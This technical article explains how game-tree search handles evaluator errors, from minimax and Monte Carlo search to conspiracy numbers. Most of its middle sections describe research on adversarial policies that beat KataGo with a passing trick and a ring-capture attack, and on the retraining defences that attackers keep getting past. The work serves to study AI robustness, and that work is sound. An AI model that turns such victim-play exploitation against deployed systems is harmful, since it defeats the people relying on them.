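# Tree search that allows for evaluator errors, and whether it makes agents harder to exploit

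## How a search turns evaluations into a decision, and how errors get through

Tree search lets a program choose an action by looking ahead. The program lists the actions open to it, works out what could follow each one, and continues until there are too many possibilities to follow. It then stops searching and uses an evaluator, a function that scores a position or a partial answer, and combines the scores to pick an action. The design is as old as computer chess. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and also finds it in Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, which defeated the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, paired a newer kind of search with neural networks, and some language-model systems now search over partial answers in a similar way.

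An opponent can steer a game towards positions that the evaluator scores wrongly. Even without an opponent, a search that keeps the highest score it finds will tend to choose positions that the evaluator scores too highly. Since the 1980s, researchers have designed searches that make some allowance for these errors. Such searches may play better on average, but they may not be harder to exploit.

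### Minimax

Chess has roughly 10^47 positions and Go about 10^170, so no program can search either game from the opening to every possible end. An evaluator without search also does badly because, as Plaat explains, a static score doesn't account for captures and other tactics that are about to happen. Programs therefore combine a partial search with an evaluator.

A game tree has the current position at its root, and each legal move leads to a new position. A leaf is a position where the search stops and the evaluator's score is used in place of further search. The backup is the rule that computes a position's score from the scores of the positions after it. Minimax, the oldest backup, assumes that both sides play their best, so a position takes the highest score among its successors when the program is to move and the lowest when the opponent is.

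Under minimax, the location of an evaluation error matters at least as much as its size. Plaat's small teaching tree has three moves at the root and three replies to each. The leaves score 6, 1 and 2 under the first move, 3, 4 and 2 under the second, and 1, 6 and 5 under the third. The opponent would pick the lowest score each time, so the moves are worth 1, 2 and 1, and the program plays the second. If the evaluator mistakenly scores the 1 under the third move as 5, that move looks worth 5 and the program plays it, although it is worth only 1 against correct replies. An error of the same size on either leaf that scores 6 would change nothing, because the opponent would not choose that reply.

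Only a few leaves can do this damage, but the decision depends heavily on them. If every position has w moves and the search looks d moves ahead, the tree has w^d leaves, and by Plaat's formula, w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 of them are enough to prove the value of the root. With ten moves per position and a depth of six, that is 1,999 leaves out of a million. Alpha-beta, the standard algorithm for minimax in chess, is fast because it skips as many of the others as it can. Plaat also warns that a long chain of maximum operations tends to magnify noise in the leaf scores. In extreme cases, a deeper search gives worse answers than a shallow one, which is called search pathology and is rare in practice.

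### Averaging, and the network that guides it

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, grows its tree one leaf at a time. Each simulation walks down from the root, adds a new leaf, obtains a score for it, and updates a running average at every position it passed. When a simulation through a move returns score z, the move's average value Q is updated by Q ← Q + (z − Q)/N, where N is the number of leaf evaluations spent on the move, including this one. N is called the move's visits and is the usual measure of search effort. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, Gelly and Silver (2011) considered backing up the maximum instead of the mean. They noted that the maximum can evaluate positions faster but is sensitive to outliers, and that the mean had proved the most robust choice in Go and elsewhere.

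Early versions of the search scored a leaf by playing random or semi-random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a neural network instead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with two outputs. The policy output gives each move a probability and is trained to match the share of visits the search gave that move. The value output estimates the expected result as a single number, with a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It is trained to predict the actual results of games the program plays against itself.

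The two outputs meet in the rule that decides where the next simulation goes. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the version in KataGo, an open-source Go program built on the same lines. At each position the simulation follows the move c with the largest value of

V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c)),

where V(c) is the average value found below that move, P(c) is its probability from the policy output (its prior), N(c) is its visits so far, N is the total over all the moves, and k is a constant that Wu set to 1.1. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves that the network finds plausible and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as visits accumulate.

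In a position with 100 visits, suppose one move has an average value of 0.55, a prior of 0.5 and 80 visits, which gives it a score of about 0.62. Another has an average of 0.50, a prior of 0.2 and 15 visits. It scores about 0.64, so the next simulation goes there. A move with a prior of 0.001 and no visits gets a bonus of 0.011 and will probably go unvisited for a long time. If that move is the opponent's winning reply, the averages above it in the tree will still look good. An error in the policy output, as well as one in the value output, can therefore mislead the search, because it can keep the refuting position out of the tree.

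When time runs out in match play, AlphaZero chooses the move with the most visits. Plaat explains that a high average may come from only a few simulations, whereas a high visit count implies a good average over many simulations.

Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural evaluator because the evaluator's spurious errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, while alpha-beta carries the largest ones to the root. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta chess program of the time, while examining 80 thousand positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. But the two programs differed in evaluator, hardware and nearly everything else, so the match is weak evidence about the effect of the backup rule.

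Averaging also cancels errors less thoroughly than it might seem to, because MCTS runs more simulations through positions with high values, which biases the average towards them. Gelly and Silver report a proof that under UCT, an older selection rule that uses a mean and a bonus but no policy prior, the root averages converge to the minimax values as the number of simulations grows without limit. With more search, averaging therefore behaves more like the minimax backup it replaced. An overrated leaf draws further simulations to nearby positions, and the average comes back down if the scores there are sound but stays high if they contain the same error.

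### Why the highest score flatters its option

Any rule that picks the option with the best score favours options whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose N options are equally good and their scores carry independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The winner is then simply the option with the luckiest error, and its average overrating is the expected largest of N normal draws. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral, which for the largest draw reduces to

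σ · N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

with φ the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The result is 0.56σ for two options, 1.54σ for ten and 2.51σ for a hundred. Growth is slow (a thousand options give about 3.24σ) but it does not stop, so a wider search with the same evaluator ends on a more inflated score. The normal curve supplies the numbers and is not needed for the effect. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gets the direction of the bias from Jensen's inequality: the expected value of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values.

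The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* when they redid a faulty simulation. If the true values of two options differ by Δ, the winner is overrated by √2 · σ · φ(Δ/(√2σ)) on average, which falls from 0.56σ when Δ is 0 to 0.21σ when Δ is 2σ.

An inflated score does harm only when it leads the program to choose a worse move over a better one. If all the moves are equally good, the choice makes no difference. Harm is most likely where the evaluator is more reliable about some moves than others. Suppose nine moves have a true value of 0 and scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a tenth leads to an unfamiliar position and has a true value of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The tenth move is the worst, but it gets the top score about a quarter of the time.

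The textbook Bayesian remedy pulls every estimate towards a prior expectation, and pulls harder where the estimate is less certain. If all the options share the same prior and the same uncertainty, this corrects the winner's score but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the program plays the same move. The decision can change only if the priors or uncertainties differ between options. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a related distinction for randomized experiments, between estimating the winner's value accurately and limiting regret over the choice, and finds that the best correction depends on the goal. The goal of a search is mainly to make a good choice. For that it needs information about where its evaluator is unreliable, which a single score per leaf does not provide.

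In a two-player tree, the search also tends to select overrated positions for the program's own moves and underrated ones for the opponent's modelled replies. These errors may happen to cancel, leaving the root value near the truth by luck. Even then, the chosen move is the one whose value the errors raised most relative to the other moves.

### Kinds of error, kinds of uncertainty

The calculations above assume the most favorable case, independent noise, where each leaf's error is drawn separately. Averaging n such errors gives a standard deviation of σ/√n, so averaging over a hundred leaves cuts the noise to a tenth.

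Averaging over many leaves removes less of the error when the errors share a cause. Suppose the evaluator misjudges whether a particular group of stones in Go can survive. The mistake affects the score of every leaf that still contains the group, however much the rest of the board varies. If n leaf errors each have standard deviation σ and any two have correlation ρ, their average has standard deviation σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.25, a hundred leaves bring this down to 0.51σ, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5σ. A shared error that raises the scores under all the root moves by the same amount doesn't change the decision, but if it affects only the scores under one move, extra visits reinforce the wrong choice.

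An opponent can also look for errors deliberately, and the evaluator's average accuracy is then no longer informative. An evaluator that is wrong in one position out of a million performs very well in ordinary games, but that rate is irrelevant if an opponent can bring about the position it misjudges. The search's own maximisation also selects for errors, though more mildly and without intent, as when a system draws many answers from a language model and keeps the one that a learned score ranks highest.

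Methods that try to allow for error usually start from an estimate of uncertainty, which can be of two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the evaluator's lack of knowledge, such as about a Go formation that almost never arose in self-play, and more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, such as the dice in backgammon, and even a perfect evaluator would face it. A value output of 0 does not distinguish the two, because it may mean that the position is known to be balanced or that the network lacks the knowledge to judge it. Chess and Go have no dice, but their training data contains something similar, because a position's training target is the result of one game, and Wu describes that result as noisy. A measure of spread that mixes the two kinds will make a program tend to avoid positions that are risky but well understood, which does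 nothing to protect it from positions that it misjudges.

### What it means to be harder to exploit

The exploitability of a fixed agent is how much more a best-responding opponent gets against it than the value of the game, which is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock has exploitability 1. One who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has exploitability 0.25, since an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

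Nobody can compute an agent's exploitability in Go, so researchers attack the agent and measure how well the attack works. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They used an adversarial policy, which is an agent trained to beat one particular victim through legal play. It need not play well in general, and theirs beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs. They assumed that the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights, and that the victim does not change. They measured the attacker's win rate and how much computation it used, so that they could rule out the trivial attack of training a stronger Go program. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. A failed attack is inconclusive because the attacker may have searched badly.

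Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the way KataGo passes. It secured one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, playing without search, passed as though the game were settled, and the adversary passed too. Under the computer rules in force, KataGo got no points for the territory where those stones remained. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games after training with 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing could no longer affect the result, with little or no loss of strength. They next made an adaptive attack, meaning one optimised against a known defence, by training a new adversary against the patched program. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, using an unrelated strategy that involves a large ring of stones.

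A defence reduces exploitability if an attacker who adapts to it needs more compute or wins less often, and only shifts it if that attacker does as well by exploiting different errors. Judged by win rate, the patch against the passing attack only shifted exploitability, though a test that only replayed the old attack would have suggested that the patch had fixed the problem. Its effect on the compute an attacker needs is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues estimate that training their attacks took under 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, far more than the 0.13 percent for the passing attack. But the larger figure also covers training to beat KataGo with search switched on, so it does not show how much of the extra compute was due to the patch.

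## The cyclic attack on KataGo, and how much ordinary search helps against it

The cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when the program played its network's first choice without any search. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo with search, using up to ten million visits per move. The adversary's win rate fell, but it still won most of the games. The researchers tried to work out how much of the fall came from KataGo evaluating positions more accurately.

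### How the attacker learned

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, whereas the adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. It learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit the victim rather than imitate it. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. The adversary's network started from random weights and is small, with each evaluation taking about a fiftieth as much compute as one by the victim's network.

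The adversary also uses tree search. Ordinary MCTS models the opponent as choosing moves the way the searching program would, which is wrong here. The adversary's search instead samples each simulated victim move from the victim's own policy output. This model is exact for a victim that plays without search but too weak for one that searches. A more accurate version runs a full victim search at each of the victim's simulated turns, but that multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the policy-only model.

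A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so the adversary was trained on a curriculum. It first played an early, weak version of KataGo that didn't search, and moved to a stronger version each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network, the curriculum raised the victim's visits in steps, mostly by doubling, until they reached 131,072. Training took 2,223 GPU-days (days on one V100 graphics processor), or 14 percent of the estimated compute used to train the victim. The adversary played under 2 percent as many games as the victim did in training, but each game took more compute to generate because the victim searched heavily.

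The later stages of the curriculum seem to have mattered. About 40 percent of the way through training, the adversary was already beating KataGo when KataGo played without search, using a cruder trick that left many of the adversary's own stones open to capture. That version almost never won against a victim with 4,096 visits. The adversary began to beat such victims consistently only near the end of training, with longer and better-hidden traps.

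Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues had developed a similar method at DeepMind in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). They observe that fixing the opponent's policy turns a two-player game into a single-player learning problem whose optimal policy is the best response to that opponent. In two small games where they could compute the true exploitability exactly, the learned attacker recovered between 86 and nearly 100 percent of it. Against a poker player that always calls, it recovered only 69 percent, so a learned attack can miss part of even a very simple weakness.

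They also point out that exploitability doesn't distinguish a strong chess program that loses to one clever line from a program that always resigns, since a best-responding opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. This is probably the more informative measure for Go, where a game is either won or lost.

### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points that touch a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

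The adversary first places a small group in one quarter of the board, where it would not normally survive. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join into a closed ring. Meanwhile the adversary plays poor moves elsewhere and falls far behind. In one game analysed by an expert on the team, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 percent before move 10. At move 74 the adversary began to surround the ring from outside, which took more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have rescued the ring at any time until move 189, and Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played for only a few months might have found a way. KataGo played elsewhere, lost the ring and so lost the game. In most such games, its estimated chance of winning falls sharply only shortly before the capture.

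David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested an explanation. The network passes information about liberties from one point to the next along a group. On a ring, this information may travel back to where it started, and the network cannot detect that it has already counted those liberties. It would then rate a ring that is nearly out of liberties as very safe.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the ring shape is responsible. They took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This didn't affect any group's prospects and moved the score by at most a point, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The result doesn't establish that the network counts liberties twice. Other Go programs have the same weakness, including one built on a different type of network.

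Rings of this kind are rare in normal play, so self-play gave KataGo little practice with them. Its error is epistemic and affects a whole family of positions. The expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move.

### Win rates against more search

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human player. At that setting, the adversary won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against the patched version and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. Its win rate against the unpatched version fell to 82 percent over 50 games at one million visits and 72 percent over 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

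Fifty games leave wide margins of error. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 69 to 91 percent at one million visits and about 58 to 84 percent at ten million, so the last tenfold increase in visits may have made no difference. The two settings also used different numbers of parallel search threads (10 and 1,024), and more threads tend to weaken play at a given number of visits.

Even if the figures are exact, more search helped KataGo much less against the adversary than it does in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues extrapolate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, a fiftyfold increase, adds about 834 Elo points to an older KataGo network, enough to win some 99 games in 100 against the version with less search. Against the adversary, an increase of more than 2,000-fold raised KataGo's win rate from under 3 percent to 28 percent.

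An earlier attack's win rate fell much faster as its victim searched more. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues' method won 90 percent of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that used no search, and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits. They estimate that the replica at 800 visits plays somewhere between the level of a top-300 professional and slightly above the best humans. The two attacks had different victims and were trained differently, so the steeper drop could mean that search protected the AlphaZero replica better or that the attack on it was weaker.

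A falling win rate could also be misleading, and Wang and colleagues give three reasons. The adversary's low-compute model of the victim gets less accurate as the victim searches more. The victim also becomes less like the opponents the adversary trained against. And a victim that searches more might form fewer rings without judging them any better.

They found direct evidence of the modelling problem. In 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, the adversary lost nine. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. When they gave the adversary a model of the victim that included some search, it found the winning move in all five positions. A simulated search of 10 visits was enough in one position, while another needed 100,000. If the adversary had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92 percent instead of 82.

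### Searching the lost positions again

To separate KataGo's judgement from these other effects, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each game, the expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. They reran KataGo's search from that position with more visits and recorded which move it ranked first. An inconclusive move postpones the decision, for example by making a threat that the opponent has to answer.

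| Visits | Winning move first | Inconclusive move first | Losing move first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Because the positions are fixed, neither the adversary's model of the victim nor KataGo's tendency to form rings can explain the improvement. More search leads KataGo to better moves in these positions, though progress was not perfectly steady. In one game, the search ranked the winning move first at 50,000 visits, dropped it at 100,000 and ranked it first again at 250,000.

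The test was fairly easy for search, though. The ten games came from an older version of the adversary, whose training curriculum stopped at victims with 256 visits, and the expert chose positions with relatively clear right and wrong moves.

### Why thousands of leaves can share one mistake

Suppose KataGo is choosing between a move that saves the ring and wins the game, and a move that gains a few points elsewhere but loses the game. Under the second move, every leaf before the capture still has the ring on the board, and the network scores each of these leaves as, say, a 99 percent win. Averaging ten thousand of these scores still gives 99 percent, because they all contain the same error.

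The network correctly evaluates the position after the saving move as winning, but it would have scored that position highly anyway, because it already evaluates the ring as safe. Saving the ring therefore shows no benefit in the search, and moves that gain points elsewhere score slightly higher.

New information comes only from leaves beyond the capture, where the ring is gone and the network can evaluate the board normally. At first these leaves hardly affect the average. If 10 leaves in 10,000 lie beyond the capture and score 1 percent, the average is still 98.9 percent. Because the search favours the opponent's best replies, it directs more simulations to these leaves, and with enough visits the average falls. This may take a long time, because the policy output probably has the same error and gives the capturing moves a low prior.

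By comparison, very little search was enough to stop the passing attack. Its adversary won almost every game against KataGo without search, but only 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo at all at 32 or more visits. After KataGo passes, the adversary's own pass ends the game, so a search that looks two moves ahead reaches a finished game, where the score comes from the rules instead of the network. The search has to get through a whole capturing sequence before it can find the refutation of the ring attack.

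An attacker can make that sequence longer. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 wins by the older adversary against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against KataGo with ten million. For each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture until the capture itself. The average was 6.36 moves in the games with 1,600 visits and 8.36 in those with ten million, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). If the search has to consider three plausible moves at each turn, two extra moves multiply the number of lines by nine.

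Selection may explain part of the difference, since KataGo with ten million visits would escape most short traps and those games would never enter the sample. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small, because the adversary won most of its games at that setting. Either way, short traps stopped working with more search. Six of the 25 games against the weaker search were decided by a three-move trap. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in five of those six positions, and it found the sixth by 2.5 million. None of the sampled wins against ten million visits used a trap shorter than five moves.

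Finally, they took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using one million visits per move, and searched each with one billion. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. Five is a small sample, but a billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments, so more search isn't a realistic remedy for traps like these.

### Retraining the victim

If the network misjudges rings because it has rarely encountered them in training, training on rings should help. From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo's then-current network with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing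 a ring, though the ring now tended to be at the side of the board instead of in a corner.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise against two later networks. The table pairs each network with the ring attack trained against it. "Extra training" is the training the attacker received beyond that of the earlier adversary it started from.

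| KataGo network | Extra training (GPU-days) | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Before the May 2024 network, Wu had added positions from the attack on the December 2023 network to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues found that the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 percent against the older network to 3 percent against the newer one. They then trained a replacement against a victim with KataGo's uncertainty weighting switched on. It needed about a quarter of the extra training that the previous attack had needed, and it did better against both networks. Against the December 2023 network, it won 35 percent of games at 65,536 visits, where the previous attack had won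 27 percent. Because the replacement was stronger against the older network too, its success doesn't show that the newer network was easier to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the previous attack had taken a slow curriculum and happened to settle on a narrow form of ring that was hard to improve. Still, these figures give no sign that attacking each new network took more training.

The attack on the May 2024 network used 9 percent as much compute as training that network did, counting all the training inherited from earlier adversaries. By the same accounting, the original attack used 10 percent rather than 14, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.

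They also tried a more systematic defence. They took the KataGo network that the original attack had beaten, trained it against the current adversary, trained the adversary against the result, and repeated the cycle nine times. In each round, the victim learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits. But the ninth victim still lost to the ninth adversary in 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and in 42 percent at 65,536. The defence also weakened ordinary play, as the ninth victim lost 66 percent of its games against the network it started from when both used 4,096 visits.

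The ninth adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the victim, an advantage that an outsider would probably lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new attacker against the ninth victim alone, starting from an early version of the original adversary. This attacker used 5 percent of the compute that went into the victim. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, a level at which KataGo is already superhuman, and 4 percent at 4,096 visits. Another attacker, which started from the finished original adversary, won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096.

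Retraining and search together worked well against these two attackers, whereas the original adversary had won nearly all its games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits. By the compute measure, the ninth victim was harder for an outsider to exploit, at least up to the budgets tried. But the ninth adversary's results show that the ninth victim still had weaknesses at high search, and a stalled attack may still succeed with more training. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that also worked against victims with far more search.

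Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search a victim needs to beat a copy of itself whose search is held fixed, and used this as a baseline for the value of search. The defended victims needed more extra search than this to beat the strongest adversaries, which is striking because each of these adversaries is a weak Go player. Against the attacks that weakened at 4,096 visits, search helped about as much as the baseline predicts, or more.

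The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so their results don't show how well its 2025 and 2026 networks resist attack. By then, training KataGo on known rings had repeatedly defeated the known attack, but each time, further training of the attacker had produced a new ring attack that worked. Unless the later networks learned something more general about rings, an attacker who repeated that training would have a good chance against them too.

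## Conspiracy-number search in chess: counting the evaluations that must be wrong

KataGo's averages stayed wrong because thousands of leaves contained the same error. In minimax, one misjudged leaf can be enough to change the move, as it was in Plaat's small tree. In *Conspiracy numbers for min-max search* (1988), David McAllester of MIT proposed counting how many leaf scores would have to change to change the root's value, and using that count to decide where to search next.

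The conspiracy number of a value v is the smallest number of leaf scores that must change for the root's value to become v, and the leaves whose scores would change are called conspirators. A leaf's score may change because the evaluator was wrong about it or because a deeper search produces a better-informed score. If changing one leaf could overturn the root value, the program has good reason to examine that leaf again, but if it would take ten, the program can probably use its time better elsewhere.

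### The recursion

A program can work out the counts from the leaves upwards. *Using Conspiracy Numbers for Improving Move Selection in Minimax Game-Tree Search* gives rules that amount to the following (Vu, Ishitobi and colleagues, 2016).

| Position | Changes needed to bring its value down to v | Changes needed to bring its value up to v |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf that is already at v or beyond | 0 | 0 |
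| Leaf that is not | 1 | 1 |
| Finished game with the wrong result | infinite | infinite |
| Program to move | sum over the children | smallest among the children |
| Opponent to move | smallest among the children | sum over the children |

When the program is to move, it can switch to any move that still scores well, so the position's value falls only if every good move fails. The count for lowering the value is therefore the sum of the counts for those moves. One improved move is enough to raise the value, so the count for raising it is the smallest count among the moves. When the opponent is to move, the sum applies to raising the value and the smallest count to lowering it. A finished game has an infinite count because its result comes from the rules of chess and cannot be wrong.

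Suppose the program chooses between moves A and B, the opponent replies, and the program moves once more before the search stops. Each move allows two replies. After A, the leaves score (6, 5, 5) for one reply and (7, 6) for the other. After B, they score (3, 4) and (8). The program would choose the highest-scoring leaf, so the replies to A are worth 6 and 7, and the replies to B are worth 4 and 8. The opponent would choose the reply with the lower value, which makes A worth 6 and B worth 4, so the program plays A.

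To bring A down to 3, the opponent needs only one reply that achieves it. The reply with leaves (6, 5, 5) would take three changes and the reply with leaves (7, 6) would take two, so the count for A is two. Applying the same rules to the root gives these conspiracy numbers:

| Root value | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy number | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

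The count is 0 at the current value and never falls as the target moves further away in either direction. It doesn't depend on how much each leaf changes, so a leaf that goes from 3 to 4 and one that goes from 3 to 400 each count as one conspirator.

### A safe value and a safe decision

The root value in this tree is fairly hard to lower. Two leaf values must change to bring it down to 4, so if only one leaf is wrong, A is still worth at least 5.

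The choice of A is less secure. If one of the leaves under B rises from 3 to 7, the reply above it becomes worth 7. The opponent's other reply is already worth 8, so B becomes worth 7 and overtakes A. Changing one leaf is therefore enough to change the decision, although pushing A below B would require lowering two of A's own leaves.

The effect of such an error depends on its direction. Suppose the evaluator scores the leaf as 3 but its true value is 7. The program plays A, gets 6 and misses a move worth 7. If the evaluator instead scores the leaf as 7 but its true value is 3, the program plays B, which the search values at 7, and gets 4. An opponent who looks for positions that the evaluator overrates would aim for the second outcome. The program cannot determine which error has occurred, but the count is one in both trees, which shows that changing a single leaf would reverse the choice.

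Errors under both moves can also combine. If all scores are whole numbers, B overtakes A when, for some v, A is worth v or less and B is worth v + 1 or more. The two moves share no leaves, so the program can add the two counts and take the lowest total over all v. For v = 3, 4, 5 and 6, the totals are 2, 3, 2 and 1, so the decision's count is 1. With more than two moves, the program repeats the calculation for every rival to the chosen move.

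### Growing the tree

McAllester's search aims for a stable root value. As Vu and colleagues describe it, the programmer sets a threshold T and a width W. The search treats any value that needs more than T conspirators as unlikely, and stops when the range of remaining values is no wider than W. Until then, it repeatedly picks the highest or lowest remaining value, preferring the one that needs more conspirators because it is closer to elimination. Each time, it expands one of the leaves that could produce that value, scores the new positions, and updates the conspirator counts on the path back to the root.

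With T = 1, the values still possible in the example are 5 to 8. Suppose the search tries to eliminate 8. The single conspirator for 8 could be either the 3 or the 4 under move B, so the search has to expand both. The opponent is to move at each of these leaves. Expanding the 4 might reveal two replies that score 4 and 4, and expanding the 3 might reveal two that score 3 and 5. Neither leaf's backed-up value changes, but raising either of them to 8 now takes two changes instead of one, so 8 drops out of the range.

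These two expansions also protect the decision, since changing a single leaf can no longer make B better than A. But the search continues, because changing one leaf under A could still move the root value to 5 or 7, though neither value would make the program prefer B. A search for a stable value can therefore spend much of its time ruling out changes that wouldn't affect the choice of move.

The trees tend to be deep and narrow. In a forced line, each position has only one move that holds the program's value, so no second move adds to the count. The count stays at 1 however far the search follows the line, so the search keeps going. People calculate combinations in a similar way, and the search does this without any chess-specific rule about checks or captures.

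The method chooses its next leaf from anywhere in the tree, so it has to keep the tree in memory. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, searches of this type usually need huge amounts of memory. The method also needs a separate count for each possible value. If the evaluator scores positions in hundredths of a pawn from −10 to +10, the program may need 2,001 counts at every position. According to the wiki's *Conspiracy Number Search*, the fine-grained scores that good positional play requires make the search inefficient and unstable.

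According to the wiki, early conspiracy-number programs also needed a lot of computation for quiescence search at the leaves. Chess programs usually finish with this search, which follows captures until the position is calm, so that the evaluator does not score a position halfway through an exchange. Alpha-beta keeps the computation low by supplying bounds beyond which a score cannot matter, but these early programs had no such bounds.

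Several researchers tested and modified the method around 1990. Jonathan Schaeffer published an analysis of it in a volume on computer chess in 1989 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1990. Also in 1990, Maarten van der Meulen compared the published versions and proposed three improvements. Vu and colleagues cite Schaeffer's paper in judging the method not very successful, and say it received little attention after these studies.

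### What alpha-beta throws away

Alpha-beta was hard to beat because it skips most of the tree. Plaat calculates that an optimal algorithm would reach a depth of 10 in the time plain minimax takes to reach a depth of 5. A competing algorithm that examines more positions per level has to choose them very well to compensate.

Conspiracy numbers depend on some of the positions that alpha-beta skips. In the example, alpha-beta would first compute a value of 6 for A's first reply. At A's second reply, it would stop after the 7 and skip the 6 beside it, because the opponent already has a better option. Under B, it would compute a value of 4 for the first reply and skip the 8, because B could no longer beat A.

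Alpha-beta finds the right minimax move after evaluating six of the eight leaves. But the skipped 6 is why A can remain the best move even if the score of 7 is wrong. The skipped 8 is why a single error is enough to make B look best, since a low score there would let the opponent still keep B's value low. A program that measures how secure its decision is must therefore evaluate at least some of the leaves that alpha-beta skips, and in a timed game this means it can't search as deeply.

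Alpha-beta programs can get part of the benefit of conspiracy-number search with less computation by using singular extensions, which Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu described in 1990. The program searches a move more deeply when the move is much better than all its alternatives. An error in that move's score would do more harm because no alternative is nearly as good. The program tests one position at a time and doesn't need to keep counts for the whole tree.

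### Two depths instead of many counts

*Alpha-beta-conspiracy search* (McAllester and Yuret, 2002) incorporates the idea into alpha-beta search. It reprints an internal report from the early 1990s that specialists often cited but few others knew.

Their version replaces the separate counts for each possible root value with two counts. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the lower-bound conspiracy number is the number of leaf scores that must change to lower the root value by a margin δ, and the upper-bound number is the number that must change to raise it by δ. In the example tree, with a margin of 2, the lower-bound number is 2 and the upper-bound number is 1. With a margin of 1, both are 1.

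To establish a root value, alpha-beta has to find a strategy for each side. The program's strategy guarantees it at least that value, and the opponent's strategy guarantees that the program gets no more. Programmers had long known that searching forced moves more deeply helps. McAllester and Yuret observe that in the program's strategy, only the program's own forced moves matter. If the program has several good moves at some point, it can play another when one turns out to be bad. If it has only one, the guarantee depends on that move, so the move should be searched more deeply. The opponent's forced moves don't affect this, because the program's strategy has to answer every reply anyway.

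Each position therefore has two depths, one for each side's strategy, so a line can be deep enough for one strategy and too shallow for the other. McAllester and Yuret derive the procedure from conspiracy numbers and support its structure with two theorems that connect the procedure to those numbers.

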